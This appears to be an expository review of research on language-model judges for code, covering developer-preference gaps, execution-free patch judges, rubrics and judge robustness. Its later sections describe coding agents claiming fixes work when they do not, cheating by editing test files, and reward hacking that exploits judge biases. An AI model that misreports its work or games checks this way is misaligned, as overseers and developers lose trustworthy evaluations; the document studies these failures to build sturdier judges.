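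The first step would be easier and more objective with code, since an experimenter could pair programs that both pass a thorough test suite. The baseline would then be how often *other* judges choose the same program from each pair. If they choose it as often as the judge that wrote it does, the program is probably just more appealing. Pairs of correct programs would not show whether favouritism leads a judge to accept bugs, so the experiment would also need pairs in which only one program works.

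## Judging the quality of code rather than its correctness

Two programs can both be correct and still differ in quality. The function `common` had two correct versions, a single line using sets and a loop that builds up a list. One developer may prefer the single line because it is short, and another the loop because it is easy to follow. Tests cannot settle which version is better, whether an edit fits the rest of a file, or whether an answer is useful. To check a judge's ratings of quality, researchers have to compare them with people's choices, as Zheng and colleagues did with prose.

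### Three sets of real choices

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, by Mittal, Shar and colleagues, makes this comparison with a method called TRACE. It uses about 500 choices from each of three settings:

- **Completion:** an add-on for a code editor suggests two ways to continue the code at the cursor, and the developer inserts one.
- **Editing:** the developer selects some code, describes a change and picks one of two edited versions.
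- **Chat:** a user of a public comparison site asks for code and votes for one of two answers.

For completion, the team kept only cases where the developer took the second suggestion, since people may accept the first without reading the other.

Of the 13 judges, seven are general models, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, four are models trained as judges, and two are reward models, which score each answer separately. None dates from 2026.

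### Two ways to count agreement

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the judge picked the developer's choice both times. Consistent accuracy leaves out pairs in which the judge changed its choice or gave no usable answer, and gives the share it got right among the rest. These are GPT-5's results on edits, worked out from the published percentages:

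| GPT-5's verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The developer's choice in both orders | 204 |
| The other edit in both orders | 178 |
| Changed with the order, or unusable | 118 |

GPT-5's overall accuracy is 204 out of 500, or 40.8%, and its consistent accuracy is 204 out of 382, or 53.4%. The lower figure is still better than guessing. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would match the developer in both orders only 25% of the time, and a judge that always picked the first candidate would never do so.

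Each cell below gives consistent accuracy, overall accuracy and the share of pairs without a stable verdict, in percent. The last figure is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1, 55.6, 18 | 54.0, 38.8, 28 | 64.5, 52.4, 19 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7, 54.2, 14 | 53.4, 40.8, 24 | 62.3, 51.6, 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7, 41.0, 38 | 52.0, 28.6, 45 | 65.2, 45.4, 30 |
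| Skywork Critic 70B | 63.3, 48.6, 23 | 56.1, 32.0, 43 | 61.9, 51.6, 17 |
| Atla Selene 1 70B | 62.0, 46.0, 26 | 54.4, 30.4, 44 | 67.4, 24.4, 64 |

The best consistent accuracies were 68.1% on completion, 56.1% on editing and 67.4% on chat, or 6 to 18 points above chance. Consistent accuracy, the more favorable measure, excludes pairs on which the judge had no stable verdict. Atla Selene 1 leads on chat only because 64% of its pairs were excluded.

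On editing, Skywork Critic agreed with the developer's choice 160 times and disagreed 125 times. Random guessing would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and Skywork was the best of 13 judges, so there is little evidence that any of them could predict which edit a developer would choose.

When a model judging quality changes its choice, the two candidates may just be about equally good, and Mittal and colleagues didn't allow ties. Counting every change as a failure is therefore harsh. If each change counts as half right, as it in effect does in CodeJudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 scores about 65% on completion, 53% on editing and 62% on chat. The same model averaged 79.9% on CodeJudgeBench, where tests determine the labels.

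### How TRACE compares what judges and developers value

To find out why judges and developers disagree, Mittal and colleagues first compiled a list of criteria. They had GPT-4o describe how the two candidates differed in a sample of pairs, had people write their own list, and used a model to merge the results.

A language model then scored every pair on every criterion, giving −1 if candidate A does better, +1 if B does and 0 if they tie. One criterion for edits is "explicitness and clarity". In the paper's example, `active_users = len(u)` with a comment above it does better on this criterion than `a = len(u)`. The comment and the longer name would be surface cues in a test of correctness, but here they are part of what the judge should assess.

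Finally, the team fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. A logistic regression turns the scores into a probability:

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …))

Each *s* is a pair's score on one criterion, and each coefficient *β* measures how strongly that criterion influences the choice. The gap for a criterion is the judge's coefficient minus the developers'.

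Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer B explains its code at greater length and the two answers are otherwise equal. If the developers' coefficient for explanation is −0.3, they choose B with probability 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 43%. If the judge's coefficient is +0.5, it chooses B 62% of the time. The coefficients differ by 0.8, so the judge's odds of choosing B are e^0.8, or about 2.2, times the developers' odds.

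A negative gap may just mean that the judge favors a quality less strongly than developers do. If the coefficients for clarity are 1.0 for developers and 0.4 for the judge, both prefer the clearer candidate, but developers choose it 73% of the time and the judge 60%.

### Where the preferences differ

After pooling the judges, Mittal and colleagues found significant gaps on eight criteria. Their discussion centres on these five:

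| Setting | Judges gave more weight to | Judges gave less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Editing | | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity |

In one completion task, the code must compute, for each day, the number of consecutive days ending that day on which a stock's price was no higher than that day's price. One suggestion handled every day in the same loop, and the other explicitly set the first day's answer to 1 and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges with a stable verdict chose the compact one. A five-to-three split is weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates the kind of difference that the coefficients describe.

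Judges and users disagreed most clearly in chat, where judges favoured longer explanations of code and users favoured shorter ones. The judges did so even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Their preference is more like the length bias of prose judges than like the leniency caused by unused functions, because an explanation can be useful.

The earlier paper *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024) assumes instead that people like detailed explanations, formatting and comments. It gives Claude 3.5's answers as an example, in contrast to a model that mostly returned bare code. Both papers could be right if people want some explanation but not much. Mittal and colleagues also removed prompts that mainly asked for an explanation, so their result applies to users who wanted code.

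### How solid the gaps are

A judge whose choices are more predictable than developers' will have larger coefficients even if it gives the criteria the same relative weight. Suppose developers' coefficients for two criteria are 0.4 and 0.2 and a judge's are 0.8 and 0.4. Both weight the first criterion twice as heavily as the second, but the judge's choices follow the criteria more closely, so TRACE would report that it overweights both. A difference in predictability can't explain the result for explanations in chat, where the developers' and judges' coefficients have opposite signs.

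The test for a single judge's gap also seems to report gaps too readily. It checks whether the uncertainty range around the judge's coefficient includes the developers' coefficient, which it treats as exact. But the developers' coefficient is also an estimate, based on about 500 choices. If both coefficients were equally uncertain and there were no real difference, the test would report a gap about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Using more judges doesn't help, because they are all compared with the same developers' choices.

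The scores are also open to doubt. When Mittal and colleagues repeated the scoring, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, so the scorer is stable, but it can still be wrong. A language model's ratings of clarity may be closer to another model's than to a developer's.

### Developers disagree too

Three engineers voted on 30 pairs from each setting, with the same limited context as the model judges. Their majority vote matched the original developer's choice in 83% of completion pairs, 67% of editing pairs and 70% of chat pairs. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the best model judges trail human agreement by 12 to 23 percentage points.

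That comparison favours the engineers because the model judges' overall accuracy counts every change of choice as a failure. If changes count as half right, Claude Sonnet 4 trails the engineers by about 19 points on completion, 14 on editing and 8 on chat. With only 30 pairs, chance could move the engineers' scores by 13 to 17 points either way, so only the completion gap is reasonably clear.

A majority vote also cancels some individual mistakes. If three engineers each matched the developer 64% of the time and erred independently, their majority would match about 70% of the time. A single engineer might therefore do little better on chat than Claude's 62%.

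A larger study found even less agreement among developers. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into functions), readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer one program) to 5 (strongly prefer the other).

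Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The difference was largest for commenting, at 1.93, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if each expert had rolled a die to choose a rating. A judge therefore has no single expert opinion on commenting to match. The experts didn't necessarily choose at random, since people with strong but opposite tastes would also differ a lot.

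GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, reproduced the experts' overall spread of ratings better than the four other models in this comparison. But its ratings were 1.85 points away from the average expert rating for the same pair, compared with 1.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experts differed from each other by only 1.74 points, even though a rating is usually closer to an average than to another person's rating. A model can therefore learn how often developers prefer each kind of code without learning in which pairs they prefer it.

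Mokhova and colleagues also asked 13 models which kind of code they preferred, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and then had them choose between two programs, one of each kind. GPT-5 mini chose the program matching its stated preference only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. Qwen3-8B did so 90% of the time, but its answers matched because it was choosing by position, and when the team swapped the options, it never chose the same one again.

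These contradictions mean that a judge told to "prefer well-commented code" may not reliably pick the better-commented program.

### Agreement is better when the criteria are explicit

Other studies report much closer agreement between models and people. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build whole projects, compared a model's reviews with those of several people who used the same written criteria. The model's scores for readability and organisation correlated strongly with the average human scores. The model also agreed with the human majority 85.2% of the time on whether a project broke an explicit requirement.

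This is consistent with TRACE because the tasks differ. The *ProjDevBench* reviewers applied written criteria to whole projects, and averaging their scores reduced the effect of individual taste. TRACE's judges had to guess which of two suggestions one developer wanted, when both might have been good. A judge's scores can also correlate strongly with the reviewers' scores and still all be too high or too low.

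Judging descriptions of code is closer still to judging prose. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, cites correlations of 0.59 to 0.84 between human scores and a judge's scores for summaries. Results outside English are less encouraging. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12,500 model-written code comments, labelled by people, in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Judges agreed with the human labels better than other automatic measures did, but they tended to be too critical and missed important errors of language and meaning.

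Some favourable results come from comparisons with very few human raters. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that Wang, Guo and colleagues compared model judges with only two human raters before concluding that the models could replace people in some software-engineering tasks.

Mittal and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding TRACE's criteria to the prompt. The added list doesn't include how much the particular developer cares about each criterion. On the completion task, GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy, calculated from their figures, rose from 51% to 54%. Prometheus 2, a small model trained as a judge, became more accurate on the pairs it judged consistently, but it gave a stable verdict less often, and its overall accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

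### Whose bias is it?

A gap between judge and developer shows only that they value different things. Suppose an editor offers a developer the faulty three-line version of `common` and the correct loop, and the developer, in a hurry, inserts the shorter one. A judge that picks the loop is right about the code, but TRACE would count its verdict as an error. Over many such cases, the judge would seem to overweight functional alignment, and Mittal and colleagues found a gap in that direction for completion.

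The error would then be in the developers' choices. The published results don't show how often this happened, but an experimenter could find out by running tests on both candidates in the pairs where judge and developer disagree. If the judge's choice passes and the developer's fails, the developer made the mistake.

When both candidates pass the tests, the developer's preferences matter more. A developer who asked for a small change and dislikes long explanations isn't wrong to do so, and a judge that keeps rewarding long explanations is biased when it judges code for that developer. The same preference could suit a beginner who wants to learn from the answer. A company choosing a coding assistant should therefore compare the judge's preferences with those of its own developers, not those of voters on a public site.

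Some disagreements come from missing information. A developer may choose an edit because it follows a team convention that appears nowhere in the file, and the remedy is to tell the judge about the convention. Some of the material Mittal and colleagues used was also too long for several judges. Atla Selene 1's overall accuracy on completion was 47% when the material fitted within its limit and 18% when it had to be cut.

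Judges can also make mistakes about quality that anyone can check. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs of programs that differed in computational complexity, where GPT-5 mini had disagreed with at least one expert. Sometimes the model and the expert had considered different cases, one the average and the other the worst, and either choice could be reasonable. In other cases, the model chose an inefficient program because it looked simpler, or ignored well-known limits on an algorithm's speed. Timing the two programs on large inputs would reveal such mistakes.

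## Judging patches written by coding agents

The judges discussed so far mostly assessed short, self-contained programs. A coding agent usually changes a few lines of a repository, the set of files that make up a software project, so whether its patch is correct can depend on code that the patch doesn't show. The judge may also see the agent's record of its work, which includes its stated reasoning, the commands it ran, their output and a closing report. Developers use the judge's score to choose among several patches for the same problem, or as a reward when they train the agent.

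Suppose an agent is asked to fix a function, `common`, that loses the order of its results. It rewrites the function but leaves the bug in. It then tries the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, gets 2, 3, and reports that the fix works and that it has handled all edge cases. The output is weak evidence for the fix, because these numbers come out in order even with the bug. The agent's report adds no further evidence, but a judge that reads the whole record may be swayed by both the output and the report.

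### How R2E-Gym trained its judge

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an execution-free judge to choose among an agent's patches. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, each with tests that a correct patch must pass.

The judge is based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Its training data were 5,700 records of agents at work, half ending in a correct patch and half in an incorrect one. Some came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some from the team's own agent, which has 32 billion parameters. The judge saw the problem, the agent's record and the final patch, and learned to answer YES or NO. Its score is

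P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

so if it gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the patch scores 0.75.

The team's agent made 26 attempts at each problem, and the judge picked the one it scored highest. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, and the judge's picks solved 42.8%. A perfect judge would have reached 64.4%, because all 26 attempts were wrong on the remaining problems.

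### What the judge loses without the record

To find out what the judge relied on, Jain and colleagues trained new versions of it with less input:

| Input, besides the problem | Verdicts correct | Problems solved by its picks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

(The paper's label for the middle version is terse, but this is probably what it means.) The experiment didn't include a version without the patch, so it can't show how well a judge would do from the agent's account alone.

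Removing the agent's whole record lowered the judge's score at picking patches by 5.2 points, or 26 problems. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered it by 1.4 points, or seven problems, which could well be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the rest of the record, which includes legitimate evidence in the output of programs that the agent ran. Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, even though only the patch determines whether the code is correct, but their results support a weaker claim.

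The thoughts mattered more for the share of correct verdicts, where removing them accounted for 3.1 of the 3.8 points lost. One possible reason is that an agent sounds less confident on hard problems. This would help a judge predict which problems the agent fails, but not which of its 26 attempts at the same problem is best.

If accuracy drops when the agent's thoughts are removed, the thoughts were useful on average, but the drop doesn't show that they misled the judge. Measuring bias would require changing the agent's own words and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrites an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions and observations alone, though its printed example is a web shopping task rather than a coding task.

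### What attention weights can and cannot show

Jain and colleagues also examined one incorrect patch to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that the judge had accepted. They slid a window along the agent's record and measured the judge's attention to each passage as it produced its YES. The two passages that received the most attention both reported success. One listed achievements such as "Ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works."

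A longer version of the analysis shows the top four passages. One contains the output of the agent's own test script, which reported success on two examples. So the judge also attended to evidence from running the code, though that evidence was incomplete.

Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much information a language model takes from each earlier position in the text as it processes the current one. They can show that the judge drew directly on the success reports, among other text, but not that the reports caused the verdict, which might have been YES without them. They also don't show what information the judge took from those reports. By the model's later layers, the position of the word "works" can also carry information from earlier text, including the code.

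The analysis also doesn't compare this case with ones where the judge correctly accepted or rejected a patch. If the judge attends to success reports just as much in those cases, that attention can't explain this mistake. A more direct test would be to delete the two reports, or replace them with doubtful ones, and run the judge again.

### Why running tests does not settle everything

Jain and colleagues compared this execution-free judge with one that runs code. They trained another agent to study the repository and write scripts of ten tests each. The code-running judge first kept the patches that did best on the project's existing tests, then ranked those by how many of the new tests they passed. Unlike the imagined tests that Moon and colleagues had a judge write, these tests were run. But the judge's picks solved only 43.7% of the problems, about the same as the execution-free judge's.

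Many of the new tests were unhelpful. Some passed on the original, broken code, and others failed on the correct solution, mostly because the tests contained errors. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated correct from incorrect patches. This measure is strict, because a test that both a correct and an incorrect patch pass doesn't count, even if 20 other incorrect patches fail it. Still, patches that pass the same number of tests get the same score, so the judge can't choose between them.

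A few tests were "toxic," the researchers' term for tests that an incorrect patch passes and the correct ones fail. For `common`, a test with the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]` can't distinguish the faulty version from the corrected one, since both return `[2, 3]`. A toxic test would use two copies of `[6, 8, 1]` and wrongly expect `[8, 1, 6]`, which is what the faulty version returns. For some problems, up to 10% of the tests were toxic.

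The combined judge keeps only the patches with the highest execution-free scores and adds each one's score to the number of tests it passed. The score is at most one, so it mainly breaks ties. Here is an invented example that keeps the top two:

| Patch | Execution-free score | Tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 7 | 7.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | removed |

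Patch A wins even though patch C passed more tests. Removing patch C was the right decision if some of those tests were toxic. The combined judge's picks solved 51.0% of the problems, more than seven points above either judge alone. With only the project's existing tests, the combination reached 47.4%.

The gain shows that the two judges make partly different mistakes, but success reports could still influence the combined judgment by deciding ties or pushing a good patch out of the top group.

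Even good tests can't show whether a patch came from legitimate engineering, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, points out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models, describes agents that found the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. A model judge may help detect such cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents chances to cheat on programming problems, for instance by editing the test files. They found that a model judge detected clear cases very well and that extra hidden tests added little.

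### Criteria written from the repository

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) split judging into two steps. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good patch. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or not met, without running any code.

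The criteria cover four areas: whether the patch changes only what it needs to, whether it does what the problem description requires, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each criterion has a weight from one to three, and the patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A short rubric for `common` might give "returns the elements in sorted order" a weight of three, "handles lists with nothing in common" two and "changes no other function" one. The faulty function meets only the last two, so it scores 3/6, or 0.5, if the judge notices the lost order.

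Raghavendra and colleagues had two agents make 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem. The table shows the share of problems that each method's picks solved:

| Method | Qwen3-32B's patches | Qwen3-Coder-30B's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Direct score from GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50.2% |
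| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Part of the benefit came from studying the repository. When Claude wrote the criteria from the problem description alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. For one problem, the criteria written without access to the repository vaguely required a change to the parts of the code "handling relational operators", while those written with access specified the method to add and the class to put it in.

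Rubrics this precise can penalize a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere in the code. The patches that human developers wrote, all of which pass the tests, averaged 0.82 with Claude's rubrics and lost points mainly for where and how much they changed the code. GPT-5 also reviewed cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, such as when the patch missed the root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as when the criteria required one particular solution. GPT-5 had also been the grader, so a human review would be stronger evidence.

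### Premises and traces before the verdict

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, changed how the judge reasons. Their judge can search and read the repository but can't run its code or tests. It gets two patches for the same problem and decides whether they would pass and fail the same tests. If one patch is known to be correct, the answer also shows whether the other is correct.

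The prompt contains a template that the judge must fill in before giving its verdict. The judge first states premises about what each patch changes and what the tests check. For every test, it traces the code with each patch and states whether the test would pass. If the results differ, it gives the test that shows the difference. It then concludes whether the patches are equivalent.

An example from Django, a Python library for building websites, shows why this can help. Two patches should print a year as two digits, so that the year 476 becomes 76:

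```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

```python
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

With an ordinary prompt, the judge took `format` to be Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it searched for the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. Without the template, the judge had relied on the function's name, much as models did when they made wrong predictions about programs that researchers had given misleading names.

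On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the judge needed 28 steps per pair instead of ten. Judging from the percentages, about 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were different. With the template, the judge recognised 93 of the equivalent pairs, up from 78, and 58 of the different pairs, up from 55. So the template mostly stopped the judge from seeing differences that didn't exist, and the judge still missed real differences in 12 pairs. Someone who uses the judge to keep out bad patches would gain less than the overall accuracy suggests.

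In another experiment, the judge compared 200 patches, half of them correct, with the known correct solutions. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro had written the patches. Opus 4.5 was right 87.0% of the time when it explored the repository with an ordinary prompt and 93.0% with the template. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 84.5% to 91.5%. These results don't apply to ordinary code review, because the judge could read both the correct solution and the tests. They are relevant when a correct solution and tests exist but setting up a machine to run the tests costs too much.

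Some errors remained because the judge didn't finish tracing despite the instructions, or guessed what a library function does from its name. A filled-in template can also make a wrong answer look well founded. On a separate set of questions about code, the judge traced five functions carefully but missed that later code already handled the problem it had found.

### Accuracy is not resistance to bias

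Neither study measured whether surface cues change the verdicts, but Raghavendra and colleagues, citing R2E-Gym, withheld the agents' records from all the judges so that a success report outside the patch couldn't influence the score. The judges could still see comments inside the patch. The study didn't add misleading comments or measure how much useful evidence the judges lost without the records.

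Ugare and Chandra's difficult pairs included patches that looked alike but gave different test results, so a judge that relied on resemblance alone would do badly. The pairs don't test whether comments, invented claims or misleading names sway the judge. The template might protect against these because it requires the judge to trace each test, but the judge might also copy a false comment into its premises.

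*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could use tools to inspect an agent's results: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge assessed agents' work on five sets of tasks, including SWE-bench Verified. The judges were then given a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces noise but doesn't remove it.

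In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then adopted the note's verdict anyway. The comment "correct code" had a similar effect on one judge. SWE-bench Verified had fewer changes than some of the other sets, perhaps because its tests are easy to check, but it was the only set where false claims of success did more harm than false claims of failure.

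An agent's own report should carry less authority than an expert's review. Brown and colleagues' note moved verdicts about half as much when they placed it in the middle of the record as if the agent had written it. They also added one line telling Sonnet 4.6 not to trust any earlier verdict. This reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other claims.

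### When the judge's score trains the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more common. If a judge supplies the reward, the agent can adapt to the judge's mistakes.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, show that a judge can be good at picking patches but bad for training agents. They compared two judges that score patches without running them. Using the judges to pick patches improved an agent's results by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points), but training was steady with one judge and became unstable and collapsed with the other. Picking requires only that a correct patch get the highest score, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. The judge that failed in training was worse at separating correct from incorrect attempts overall, and its scores were less accurate estimates of the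 chance that a patch was correct.

Their final judge, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, worked best in combination with tests. With *s* as the judge's score between zero and one, the reward was

- 1 + *s* if the patch passed the tests
- *s* if it failed them
- *s* − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. An agent trained on the judge's score alone improved quickly at first but did less well later. The formula limits how much an agent can gain by persuading the judge, because a failed patch never gets a higher reward than a successful one. But if every attempt at a problem fails, only the judge's score distinguishes the finished ones, so a convincing report of success could raise an attempt's reward.

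The study's main results cover problems solved and score quality, not whether the agent's comments or reports became more persuasive. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have measured this for any judge of code. Raghavendra and colleagues leave to future work both training with their rubrics and the ways agents might exploit them. The closest evidence on coding agents comes from *The Verification Horizon*, which Brown and colleagues cite as finding that judges with tools become less robust as training optimises an agent against them. This finding doesn't establish that the agent learned to use surface cues.

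Evidence from outside code gives reason to worry that a coding agent's success report could mislead a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled rubric-based judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that, in mathematics, the trick a model exploited first was usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Coding agents already write success reports, so if the same holds for code, the risk depends largely on how often a judge rewards those reports when the patch is wrong.

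Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and observed when models began to exploit them. To measure the effect directly in code, a researcher could similarly plant a preference for the claim "edge cases handled", train an agent against that judge, and count how often the agent makes that claim about patches that fail their tests.
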